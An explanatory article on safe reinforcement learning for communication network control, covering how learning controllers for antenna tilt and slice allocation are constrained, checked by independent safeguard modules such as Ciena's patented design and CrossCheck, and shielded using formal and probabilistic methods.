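# Safe reinforcement learning for network control: checking an agent's actions before they take effect

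## Learning controllers in communication networks and the harm they can do

Research on safe reinforcement learning for network control aims to let a program that learns by trial and error run part of a communication network without cutting off or slowing down its users. In reinforcement learning the program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Some of the actions it tries are bad, and on a live network a bad action can freeze a video call or leave a phone without a signal. Researchers therefore place a mechanism between the agent and the network that can allow, block or change a proposed action before it takes effect.

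### What the controllers set, and how fast

Running a network means adjusting settings, such as the tilt of a base station's antenna, as traffic and radio conditions change. Tilting the antenna further down gives a stronger signal over a smaller area and less interference in neighbouring cells. But Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* that too much downtilt leaves some phones below the minimum signal they need.

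Learning controllers can also allocate capacity. Operators can divide one physical network into slices, each reserved for one type of service. A base station allocates its radio capacity in units called resource blocks, and a slicing controller decides how many each slice receives. A slice's customer usually has a service level agreement (SLA), in which the operator promises a certain latency, throughput or reliability.

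Routing can also involve setting shares. For example, a company with a leased line and an ordinary internet connection has to split its traffic between them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) works through this case at length. At the edge of the network, a video-calling application has to choose how many bits per second to send. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that make this choice about every 50 milliseconds.

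Bista puts the timescale for scheduling radio transmissions at microseconds to milliseconds, for splitting traffic at a tenth of a second to minutes, and for admitting new slices at minutes to hours. Current practice in mobile networks is near the slow end of this range. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) reports that operators usually take 15 minutes or more to collect the network's status and reconfigure it.

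O-RAN (open radio access network) is an attempt to make the radio access network, the part that connects phones to the rest of the system, faster to control. It is built from multi-vendor parts with open interfaces. Its control platform, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), comes in two versions. The near-real-time RIC runs control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts small control programs called xApps. The non-real-time RIC runs loops longer than a second, and its programs, called rApps, set policy and manage model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the E2 interface carries measurements up to the near-real-time RIC and commands back down, while the A1 interface carries guidance from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC.

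An xApp might set the number of resource blocks for a slice and the modulation and coding scheme, which determines how densely the radio signal packs data. *inRAN* (2026) uses these two settings. In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026), the agent observes the average latency and throughput of two slices and allocates bandwidth and computing power to each user within fixed totals. Much of this work is still experimental. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026), a roadmap for the field, describes a learning xApp that divides capacity among slices on open-source radio software.

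An engineer cannot review a decision that is due in 10 milliseconds, so any check has to be automatic. Measurements also arrive late. Bista describes an agent that decides every second using data that is two seconds old. A gate that reads the same data also misses any changes in the network during those two seconds.

### How a reinforcement learning agent works

The antenna-tilt agent of Aumayr and colleagues is a simple example that shows all the parts of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a state, which here consists of one cell's current tilt and three key performance indicators (KPIs) that measure the risk of poor coverage, insufficient capacity and poor signal quality. It then picks an action, which is to change the tilt by −1, 0 or +1. After the network responds, the agent receives a reward of −log(1 + COV² + CAP² + QUAL²), where the three terms are the KPIs after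 the change, so lower risks give a higher reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the agent's policy, and the agent learns by changing it to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the estimates it is based on.

The agent usually tries to maximise a sum of rewards over time, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. Aumayr and colleagues set γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted. An agent that controls capacity, however, has to weigh consequences several steps ahead, because a queue that builds up now delays packets later.

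An agent cannot value an action it has never tried, so it must sometimes explore by picking actions other than the one that currently looks best. *ColO-RAN* (2021) shows this in a slicing xApp on a radio emulator. The xApp chose all its possible actions about equally often at the start of training and favored a few of them only after it gained experience.

Learning controllers are attractive because the rules now in use leave much room for improvement. Google Congestion Control, a widely deployed rule-based program for video calls, raises its target rate by 5% when packet loss is below 2%. In one trace that Agarwal and colleagues recorded, it took 3 seconds to adjust to a drop in bandwidth. In another trace, it took 40 seconds to make use of bandwidth that had recovered. On the slicing testbed of Liu and colleagues, a rule-based controller used 52% of the available resources to meet every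 SLA, while their trained agent used 20%.

### What exploration does to users

Those gains come after training. Agarwal and colleagues studied the training period by letting an agent learn online on a video-conferencing testbed and comparing its calls with the performance of Google's rules. The average bitrate was lower in 62% of calls, by up to 1.9 megabits per second, when a typical call runs at about 1. The video froze more in 43% of calls. The agent had a simple safeguard that handed control back to the rules on signs of overload, but it reacted after the damage had begun. Operators of large conferencing platforms told the researchers that this disruption was their main reason for not adopting such systems.

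Learning agents seem to do no better in network slicing. Liu and colleagues trained an agent whose reward included a fixed penalty for breaking the SLA, but its average SLA violation still exceeded 30% during online learning, while the rule-based controller had none. In the tilt experiments, on a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users, the unrestricted agent at first performed well below the operator's existing rules, with a much higher risk of poor coverage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), which deals with queues of computing jobs, reports that latencies without safeguards were ten times the worst case with them. In some runs without safeguards, the agent never learned, and queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs.

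All of these figures come from testbeds, emulators and simulations, as few operators would allow such experiments on their customers. Any estimate of the size of the harm on a production network is therefore an extrapolation.

Exploring in a simulator first helps, and most work on the subject starts there. But simulators miss part of how a real network behaves, and *Toward Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2022) concludes that some learning on the network itself remains necessary, though not for long. Estimates of how long vary. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, warn that a deployed slicing agent can take thousands of suboptimal steps before it adapts. Liu and colleagues expect weeks or months, but in their own testbed the agents converged within 100 rounds of 1,000 decisions, which could take almost three years at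 one decision every 15 minutes.

A second remedy is to learn only from records of what the existing controller did, as Agarwal and colleagues' system Mowgli does. It raised bitrates by 15–39% over Google's rules and cut freezes by at least 60%, without exploring during anyone's call. Where good logs exist, this is a strong argument against learning online at all, but it does not show that each action of the finished policy is safe. Lu and colleagues explain that a neural network can assign spuriously high values to actions that the logs hardly contain, and such an error may become apparent only when the policy takes the action.

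### Three meanings of "safe"

The strictest guarantee is that the agent stays within a stated limit at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) expresses this as a requirement that the cost of every action stay below a threshold with probability 1. Cost is a number that measures harm, such as the latency of a network slice. A violation is a step at which the limit is broken.

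A looser guarantee keeps the average or total cost under a bound. Liu and colleagues limit the average cost to 5% over 24 hours, or 96 decisions at 15-minute intervals. If a decision costs 1 when it breaks the latency limit and 0 otherwise, four bad decisions in a row produce an average cost of 4.2% for the day. That is within the bound, even though the customer has gone an hour without the service in the contract.

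Limiting the expected number of violations also limits the chance of any violation, because that chance can never exceed the expected number. If an operator wants at most a 1% chance of any violation during the day, it is enough to keep the expected number to 0.01 a day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its cost function on this kind of bound. However, meeting the 1% target does not guarantee that the expected number stays within 0.01. A controller that fails on one day in a hundred, but for ten decisions in a row, meets the target while its expected number of violations is 0.1 a day, ten times the limit. Using a bound on cumulative cost to limit the probability of a violation can therefore rule out some acceptable controllers.

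Aumayr and colleagues instead call an action safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline whose performance the operator already accepts, such as rules that a domain expert wrote. This definition is convenient where nobody can name the right limit, as with antenna tilt, but it sets a standard no higher than the baseline. Besides their rule-based controller, Liu and colleagues built one from approximate mathematical models of the network, and it had an average SLA violation of 3.13%. With that controller as the baseline, an agent that only matched it would count as safe.

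Wachi and colleagues note that stricter safety guarantees tend to reduce performance, so the choice of guarantee matters. Yet Nagib and colleagues found that most studies of learned network slicing do not distinguish limits at each step from limits on the cumulative cost.

### Training with constraints, and what it leaves open

The standard way to build safety into the learning itself is the constrained Markov decision process. It asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected cost within its budget:

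$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\; \text{for every } i$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, each c is a cost such as a latency violation, and d is the limit on that cost. 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. *SliceFed* (2026) reports that most learned slicing methods still lack such constraints and only subtract a penalty from the reward. Designers then have to guess how heavily to weight the penalty. If the weight is too small, the agent can earn more reward by breaking the limit, even after the penalty is subtracted.

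Lagrangian methods, the most common way of solving the constrained problem, adjust the penalty weight automatically during training. They alternate between improving the policy under the current penalty and updating the penalty, which rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. Because the penalty rises only after the cost has gone over budget, users of a live network will already have lost connections by then. Lu and colleagues note that the constraints hold only in expectation, and only once training has converged. Few algorithms for this formulation do better. In the table of methods that Wachi and colleagues compiled, only one online algorithm for cumulative costs has a safety guarantee that also covers training.

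Liu and colleagues trained an agent with an adaptive penalty of this kind, after a head start from imitating the rule-based controller. Its average SLA violation over the online learning phase was 2.94%. When they added a mechanism that handed control to the rule-based controller whenever it predicted trouble, the figure fell to 0.06%, and resource use hardly changed. Comparing the 2.94% with the 30% for the agent with the fixed penalty suggests that constrained training accounted for most of the reduction, though the remaining violations still matter to a customer whose contract allows none.

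An agent can still take harmful actions after its training converges. It has learned to maximize expected reward under training conditions, which allows bad steps as long as good ones offset them. Conditions also change as traffic shifts and operators revise their requirements. Nagib and colleagues point out that a new latency threshold for a slice can disrupt an agent that learned under the old one. A gate checks each action in the current state, and an operator can give it the new threshold immediately.

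### A running example

In an illustrative example that later sections reuse, a base station has 100 resource blocks to share among an urgent slice that needs low latency, a broadband slice, and a slice for sensors. The agent's reward depends mostly on total throughput, so the agent favours broadband and, listing the slices in that order, proposes (20, 70, 10). But the urgent slice needs at least 30 blocks and the sensor slice at least 10. Bista has a similar case, in which an agent proposes (15, 75, 10) while the urgent slice's latency is 7.8 milliseconds, above its limit of 6.

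The proposal fails a limit that applies at every step, because the urgent slice is 10 blocks short. It may pass a limit on the average shortfall if the slice has had enough blocks for most of the day. If the proposal is compared with a baseline, the result depends on the baseline. It is worse than a trusted controller that would have given the urgent slice 35 blocks, but better than an old rule that would have given it 15.

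The proposed action is the one the agent selects, and the executed action is the one the network applies after the check. A gate can make the two differ, which affects both the users and what the agent learns. In this example, the missing 10 blocks can come only from broadband because the sensor slice is already at its minimum.

The figure of 30 is a simplification. The SLA specifies a latency, and the number of blocks needed to meet it is hard to determine because it changes with the traffic and the radio conditions. Nagib and colleagues had no formula for this relation, so they trained a separate model to predict it. A gate that relies on such predictions will sometimes allow a bad action or block a good one because the prediction is wrong.

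## Placing a separate checker between the agent and the network

A gate can be part of the agent's own software or a separate program, called a checker, that every proposed action has to pass through. A checker takes time and sometimes blocks good actions, but it can stop mistakes that the agent cannot detect, provided it does not make the same mistakes itself.

### The path of one action

In the running example, the base station measures each slice's traffic, latency and radio conditions. It sends these measurements, called telemetry, to the near-real-time RIC, where the agent runs as an xApp. The agent reads them and proposes (20, 70, 10). Without a checker, the proposal would go straight to the controller, the software that turns decisions into commands for the equipment, and then to the base station. A checker in front of the controller compares the proposal with the urgent slice's minimum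 of 30 blocks and returns a verdict.

The checker can return one of four verdicts. It can allow the action, which the controller then applies unchanged, or block it, which leaves the current allocation in force. It can also modify the action, for instance to (30, 60, 10), or hold it and ask a human to decide.

Rejecting an action leaves the current settings in place, so it is safe only while those settings are safe. Suppose the urgent slice has 30 blocks but now needs 40 because traffic has risen, and the agent proposes 35. The checker rejects the proposal, which leaves the slice 10 blocks short instead of 5.

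*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of checks on automated network control, also includes delay and rollback among the possible responses. A rollback reverses an action the network has already applied, so it shortens the harm but does not prevent it. The checker needs a record of the earlier settings and a procedure for restoring them. Some changes, such as moving a running service, are not simple to reverse. Staged rollout, in which a change reaches a few cells before the rest, limits how many users a bad action affects.

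A checker protects the network only if the agent cannot reach the equipment by another route. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in network operations, therefore separates the right to propose a change from the right to commit it. Its gate allows a commit only if the operator's policy permits the action, the resulting network state keeps the required properties, and the evidence behind the action is intact. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists the same separation among operators' requirements, along with records linking each request to its checks and outcome. For a reinforcement learning agent, the simplest way to enforce this separation is to give only the checker the credentials that the controller accepts.

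### Ciena's safeguard module

Ciena, a maker of network equipment, has patented a detailed design of this kind. Ong, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control*, describe a "safeguard module" between an AI system, which may use reinforcement learning, and the network's controller. The first filing was in February 2019, and the European Patent Office granted the patent in April 2024. The patent reports no trial of the design.

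The design is a response to rare but large errors. Ong and colleagues show results from a neural network that estimates a property of optical fibre links. In more than 99.9% of cases, it is accurate to within 0.2 decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit in which 3 dB is roughly a doubling. In the remaining cases, the errors seem to have no limit. An average accuracy figure would hide these errors, but a single large error could disrupt a critical service.

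The patent also explains why other remedies fall short. Safeguards inside the AI system depend on how well its reward discourages bad outcomes. Several AI systems that vote on each action may all choose a harmful one. Results from tests on a small network may not hold on a large one, and an agent that keeps learning can develop bad behaviour after the tests.

The safeguard module is deterministic: it applies fixed rules and thresholds and always gives the same answer to the same input. One part receives telemetry and alarms and uses them to assess the network's state independently of the AI system. Another part intercepts the AI system's requests before they reach the equipment. The module can be much simpler than the AI system because it does not look for the best action. The operator can also replace the AI system without changing the module.

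A fuller version runs checks at two points. One module compares the AI system's account of what is happening in the network with a rule-based account before a decision is made. Another module checks the chosen action before it reaches the controller. The two accounts draw on separate data collectors, so if an attacker feeds false data to one collector, the accounts should disagree, and the first module can discard the result.

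In the patent's numerical example, the AI system estimates a quantity at 12 ± 0.1 dB, while the rule-based method gives 15 ± 4 dB, a range of 11 to 19 dB. Because the AI estimate lies inside this range, the module forwards the more precise figure of 12 dB. It would reject an AI estimate of 4 ± 0.1 dB, which lies outside the range. The module treats categories the same way: if the rules narrow an event down to type B, C or D, it accepts an AI diagnosis of B and rejects a diagnosis of A.

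The check limits the error only loosely. If the true value lies between 11 and 19 dB, an accepted estimate can be wrong by up to 8 dB, a factor of about six. This limit holds only if the rule-based range contains the true value. If the true value were 10 dB, the module would reject a correct estimate and accept a wrong one of 12 dB. A wider range would avoid that false rejection but allow larger errors.

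The patent is less exact about how the module modifies an action. Its claims specify only that the modification is "based on overlap with the deterministic decisions", so whoever builds the module must choose the calculation.

When problems persist, the module can stop the AI system and let a rule-based algorithm take over, quarantine a faulty model, or restore an earlier stable model. It can also return the network to a known stable state. Measures that change the AI system's internal state or reward function work only if that system supports them, so they are less independent of it than the basic gate is. Operators can also disable the module by setting it to passthrough mode, so its protection depends on who may use that setting.

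### What an independent checker catches

A separate checker is well suited to catching errors that originate in the agent. The checker has no reward to maximise, so in the running example it blocks (20, 70, 10) however much throughput the agent predicts. It can also block a harmful exploratory action, or one that the agent's neural network has wrongly given a high value.

Running the checker as separate code does not protect against wrong data if the checker and the agent use the same data. Suppose a faulty counter shows almost no traffic in the urgent slice, so the agent gives it 20 blocks. A checker that calculates the slice's minimum from the same counter will approve this. Using a fixed minimum of 30 would make the checker reject the proposal, but would also reserve 30 blocks on nights when the slice really is idle.

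A shared assumption is harder to detect than a shared sensor. If the agent's simulator and the checker's rule are both based on a need for 30 blocks, but interference has raised the real need to 40, both will accept (30, 60, 10). More sensors of the same kind would not reveal the error. It appears only after the action has taken effect, when the slice's measured latency exceeds its limit.

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied every major outage over five years in a large cloud provider's wide-area network, where central software chooses the routes. More than a third of the outages came from incorrect inputs to that software. In one case, a bug left about a third of the available capacity out of the network map. The software chose the best routes for that incomplete map, which caused congestion. Existing checks passed the map because it was not empty and no region was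 missing entirely. The software was a conventional optimiser, but a learning agent with the same map would have faced the same problem.

CrossCheck, which Krentsel and colleagues built in response, checks the inputs against raw router readings. The bytes leaving one end of a link should match those arriving at the other, and the traffic entering a router should match the traffic leaving it. CrossCheck uses these relations to correct faulty readings. It then tests whether the controller's traffic demand figures would produce the loads that the routers measured. A faulty router disturbs only the links around it, whereas a wrong demand figure causes mismatches along whole paths.

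The researchers ran CrossCheck alongside a production network for four weeks, without letting it affect the routes. It raised no false alarms and detected the one known error, a bug that had doubled all the demand figures in a copy of the database. Staff had taken about three days to notice it. These results are better evidence for independent checking than the patent, although CrossCheck was checking inputs, not actions.

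The outage records also support using several data sources. CrossCheck reads three classes of router signal: link status, byte counters and forwarding tables. Krentsel and colleagues found no outage in which more than one of these was faulty at the same time. But Bilal and colleagues warn that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong.

A checker can work better when it is not completely independent of the data it checks. CrossCheck estimates the true load on each link by a vote, and one of the votes comes from the demand figures it is checking. In simulations on a European research network with 30% of the counters faulty, CrossCheck raised an alarm on more than 90% of correct inputs if it did not correct the readings first. One round of voting without the demand figures lowered this rate only slightly. Including them lowered it substantially, and further rounds brought it below 2%.

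A checker can have bugs of its own, which is a reason to keep it small. CrossCheck's core logic takes about 350 lines of code, while the control software of such networks has millions. During Facebook's outage in October 2021, a bug kept an audit tool from stopping a harmful command. Communications of the ACM reports that the company did not disclose what the bug was.

### False blocks and lost performance

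Ong and colleagues concede that their module will sometimes block actions it should have allowed, and that it may keep the AI system from reaching the best performance. They argue that an operator may accept a less efficient network in return for a lower risk of major failure. They suggest using human feedback on wrongly blocked actions to improve accuracy, but they give no figures for how often these errors occur or how much performance is lost.

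Even a low rate of false blocks can be a problem, because most proposed actions are good. Suppose an agent proposes one action a second, or 86,400 a day, and one in a thousand is bad. A checker that catches every bad action but wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones would stop about 86 bad actions and 863 good ones each day, so about nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes.

Krentsel and colleagues gave priority to avoiding false alarms for this reason. They set CrossCheck's alarm threshold just below the worst agreement between demand figures and router readings seen in two weeks of normal operation. This made CrossCheck less sensitive to small errors. In simulations where a bug removed part of the demand, it detected every error of 5% or more but only 74% of those between 2% and 3%. A threshold based on two normal weeks may also be wrong for unusual but real conditions. Operators told the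 researchers that their older checks had this fault and could discard valid data during a disaster that affected many routers at once.

Safety margins reduce performance even when the checker works as intended. If the operator raises the urgent slice's minimum from 30 to 40 blocks to allow for uncertainty, the best allocation changes from (30, 60, 10) to (40, 50, 10). Broadband then loses a sixth of its capacity, including when 30 blocks would have been enough for the urgent slice.

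### How long a check can take

The check has to fit into the control loop along with everything else. Belter and Głąbowski express this as a time budget:

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \le T_{\text{control}}$$

If a loop runs every 100 milliseconds, and the agent needs 40 of those to decide and the network needs 30 to apply the action, the checker has 30 milliseconds left. That is enough to compare a few numbers with fixed limits. CrossCheck takes up to 10 seconds, which is acceptable in a network that recalculates its routes every few minutes but far too slow for an xApp. Belter and Głąbowski suggest that fast loops run only the essential checks before each action and leave deeper analysis to a parallel process, whose results can inform later decisions.

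*6G* (2026), a paper on how operators could run future networks, proposes a similar division. High-impact changes would go through a digital twin, a software copy of the network that tracks its current state. A faster learned model would screen routine decisions, and real-time loops would work within limits the operator validated in advance.

An approval can also go out of date before the network acts on it. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, traffic is low, so an energy-saving program decides to switch off a radio carrier, one of the frequency bands a cell transmits on. The checker approves, but before the command takes effect, another program forecasts a surge. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing the conditions behind each approval and testing them again before execution. In this case, the checker would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The proposal has not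 yet been tested experimentally.

### Human confirmation

Ciena's module can require an operator to confirm an action if the decision is ambiguous, could affect critical services, or has legal implications. To detect ambiguity, the module can compare the probabilities that the AI system assigns to different diagnoses and refer the case to a person if they are close, such as 55% for one fault and 45% for another. This test does not catch cases where the AI system assigns a high probability to a wrong diagnosis, so the comparison with a rule-based result is still necessary.

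While a person considers the request, the network usually keeps its old settings, so asking has the same immediate effect as blocking. If the agent decides once a second and the person takes five minutes, 300 more decisions are due before the answer arrives, and the original proposal probably no longer fits the traffic. Requests can also be frequent. If the checker in the earlier calculation referred every blocked action to a person, it would send a request about every 90 seconds, day and night.

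Operators already let some automated systems act without approval for each action. Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that its RAN Guardian, which manages mobile capacity around public events in Germany, triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own in the first month after its November 2025 launch. In its launch announcement, the company described one component that recommends measures and another that carries them out, and did not mention a person approving each one. The system uses language models and is slow by the standards of radio control. It took about three or four actions a day, few enough for a person to have reviewed them all, so it is weak evidence about control loops that run many times a second.

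TM Forum, a telecom industry association, has a certification scheme that grades network autonomy from 0 to 5. At Level 4, the system analyses, decides and acts, while people still help to set its goals. Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that the Australian operator NBN Co reached this level in June 2026 for one task, handling a weather effect that disturbs fixed wireless links. The system carries out fixes and can roll them back without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", which leaves unusual cases to people. The article also cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed human review of exceptions.

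People still set the limits and handle exceptions. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) explicitly aims for operators to define objectives and the thresholds for exceptions instead of approving individual decisions. This suits fast control loops because engineers can take days to examine a limit that the checker then applies in milliseconds. However, a mistake in the limit affects every action until someone corrects it.

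When a person does approve individual actions, the quality of the review is uncertain. Bilal and colleagues say that approval can fail because of fatigue, time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. They also warn that frequent requests with little information encourage routine approval, and a checker that wrongly blocks many actions would have this effect. Their literature search, which ran to August 2026, found no study designed mainly to follow the human side of such systems over a long period, so how often a tired reviewer approves a harmful change to a live network is still unknown.

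## Shields computed from a model of the network

The 30-block minimum in the running example applies to one allocation at a time. An action can satisfy such a rule and still lead to a state in which no later action can prevent harm. A shield computed from a model of the network allows an action only if the agent can still keep the rule afterwards, whatever happens next within the limits of the model.

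### Computing a shield step by step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard method. To illustrate it with a small version of the slicing problem, suppose the agent gives the urgent slice either 20 or 30 blocks, and each choice takes effect one step late.

The first step is abstraction, which replaces the network's many possible conditions with a short list of states. Here each state combines the slice's queue length, in levels from 0 to 3, with the number of blocks in force, either 20 or 30, for a total of eight states. The model also lists which states can follow each one. With 20 blocks, the queue stays the same or grows by one level, depending on traffic, and with 30 it stays the same or shrinks by one level. The model needs no probabilities at this stage.

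The engineer then writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Its operators include G for "at every step", F for "at some step, now or later" and X for "at the next step". If level 3 means that latency is over the limit, the rule is G(level < 3). Rules can also cover timing. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose valve, once closed, has to stay closed for two more seconds:

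$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

An operator could use the same kind of formula to stop an agent from switching an allocation back and forth.

Next, software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks any history needed to check the rule, such as how long ago the valve moved. It then combines the automaton with the model, so that each combined state includes the state of the system and the state of the automaton. Checking the queue rule requires no history, so its combined model still has eight states, while the one for the water tank has 602.

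The central step is to compute the states from which the agent can keep the rule. The software models the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst traffic the model permits, and works backwards from the unsafe states. The two states at level 3 are unsafe. The state at level 2 with 20 blocks in force is dangerous because heavy traffic can push the queue to level 3 before a new allocation takes effect. The software then looks for states in which every available action could lead to a dangerous state and finds none. The five remaining states form the winning region.

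Finally, the shield keeps only the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. At level 1 with 20 blocks in force, it allows a move to 30 blocks and forbids keeping 20. If the agent kept 20, the queue could reach level 2 with 20 blocks in force, and from there the agent could no longer rule out a violation of the latency limit. A one-step check would allow keeping 20, because that step alone could not break the limit.

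The result is a table of allowed actions for each state, so the shield needs little computation while the network is running. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule in any environment that fits the model, and that it blocks an action only if some behaviour within the model could then lead to a violation. This is a strong guarantee, but the shield gives a very rare surge in traffic the same weight as an ordinary busy hour.

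### Pre-shields and post-shields

The same table can be used in a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or in a post-shield, which checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields and post-shields both keep every executed action within the allowed set, but they can lead to different actions. Suppose a tilt agent's first choice is to tilt the antenna down, its second is to tilt it up and its third is to leave it alone, and the shield forbids tilting down. With a pre-shield, the agent tilts the antenna up. A post-shield with a fixed replacement might leave the antenna alone. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent pass its whole ranking to the post-shield, which then applies the highest-ranked safe action. In this example, that gives the same result as the pre-shield.

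The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield also depends on the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the method, notes that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Some common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any agent, including a trained one that the operator cannot modify, but its corrections can interfere with learning.

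### Allowing a small risk

On a radio network, almost every action could do harm if users moved in an unlucky way, so a shield that tolerates no risk might block nearly everything. A probabilistic shield uses a model that includes probabilities and blocks only actions whose risk is too high. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, provided the agent makes the safest choices from then on:

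$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{h-1}(s'), \qquad v_h(s) = \min_{a} r_h(s,a)$$

Here P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, h is the number of steps the calculation covers, and v is the lowest risk available in a state. In unsafe states v is 1, and in all others it is 0 when no steps remain. If leaving the tilt alone causes a coverage hole at once with probability 0.03, and otherwise leads to a state whose lowest risk is 0.01, its risk is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 0.04.

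The calculation needs a limit on the number of steps because an event with a small but constant chance at every step becomes almost certain over a long enough time. But setting the limit too low can hide a risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated choice between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other was risky but had a higher reward. With a limit of 75 steps, the trained agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its journeys were unsafe. With a limit of 100 steps, it took the safe road, and none of its journeys were unsafe.

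A relative threshold δ, between 0 and 1, compares each action with the safest one available. An absolute threshold λ sets the same limit in every state. The allowed actions are:

$$A_\delta(s) = \{a : \delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r(s,a')\}, \qquad A_\lambda(s) = \{a : r(s,a) \le \lambda\}$$

Suppose that tilting an antenna up carries a 0.01 risk of a coverage hole, leaving it alone 0.04, and tilting it down 0.20.

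| Tilt change | Risk | Relative, δ = 0.25 | Absolute, λ = 0.05 | Absolute, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.01 | Allowed (0.0025 ≤ 0.01) | Allowed | Blocked |
| None | 0.04 | Allowed (0.01 ≤ 0.01) | Allowed | Blocked |
| Down | 0.20 | Blocked (0.05 > 0.01) | Blocked | Blocked |

A relative threshold δ of 0.25 allows up to four times the lowest available risk, so leaving the antenna alone just passes, at exactly four times. A higher δ is stricter. Only the safest actions pass at 1, and every action passes at 0. The formal definition uses multiplication, but the introduction to the paper by Jansen and colleagues describes the shield as blocking actions that increase the risk "by more than a threshold", which sounds like a difference between two risks. If it were a difference, a threshold of 0.25 would allow all three actions, because even tilting down adds only 0.19 to the lowest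 risk.

The relative and absolute thresholds behave differently when conditions change. If a neighbouring site fails and all three risks quadruple, the relative shield still allows the first two actions, although leaving the antenna alone now has a risk of 0.16. The absolute shield with a limit of 0.05 allows only tilting up. A relative shield also becomes very strict when some action has no risk, because it then blocks every action that has any risk.

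### When no action passes

With the absolute threshold of 0.005, the agent has no allowed action. This can happen with an absolute threshold whenever conditions are bad enough, so the designer has to decide in advance what the shield will do in that case. It cannot happen with a relative threshold, because the safest action always passes.

One answer is to allow the least risky action, a rule built into the software that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. In this example, the antenna would tilt up, at twice the permitted risk. Brorholt and colleagues allow any action whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest (0.01 in most of their tests), which here also leaves only tilting up. Another answer is to use a fixed emergency action or a trusted controller. Leaving the antenna alone, the obvious emergency action, carries four times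 the risk of tilting up in this example.

An event missing from the model, such as the sudden loss of a site, can also put a shield in such a state. The fallback is then a best effort with no guarantee, because the model used to compute the shield no longer describes the network.

Sometimes the model has no state from which the agent can keep the rule, whatever actions it takes. The operator then has to relax the rule or give the network more capacity.

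### Small risks that add up

A shield that checks each action separately does not limit the total risk of a long run. Suppose one tilt action has a 0.04 risk of causing a coverage hole each time the agent takes it, and another has none. A shield with an absolute threshold of 0.05 allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could always choose the safe one afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action ten times, the chance of at least one coverage hole is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

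Jansen and colleagues recognised this problem and described a stricter absolute threshold, which allows an action only if it stays within the limit even when the agent makes the worst possible choices later. But this version can block every action available to the agent.

Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no design avoids the trade-off entirely. Suppose that traffic in a cell is equally likely to move east or west. After either move, the agent can leave the antenna alone, which is harmless, or tilt it down, which is certain to cause a coverage hole. The operator accepts a total risk of 0.5, a high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. An agent that tilts the antenna down after only one of the two moves meets this limit, whichever move that is, but an agent that tilts it down after both is certain to cause a hole.

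When traffic has moved east and the agent proposes to tilt down, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done if traffic had moved west. A shield that allows tilting down in both cases fails to enforce the limit, and one that forbids it in either case interferes with an agent that was within the limit. So for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with some agent that already meets it.

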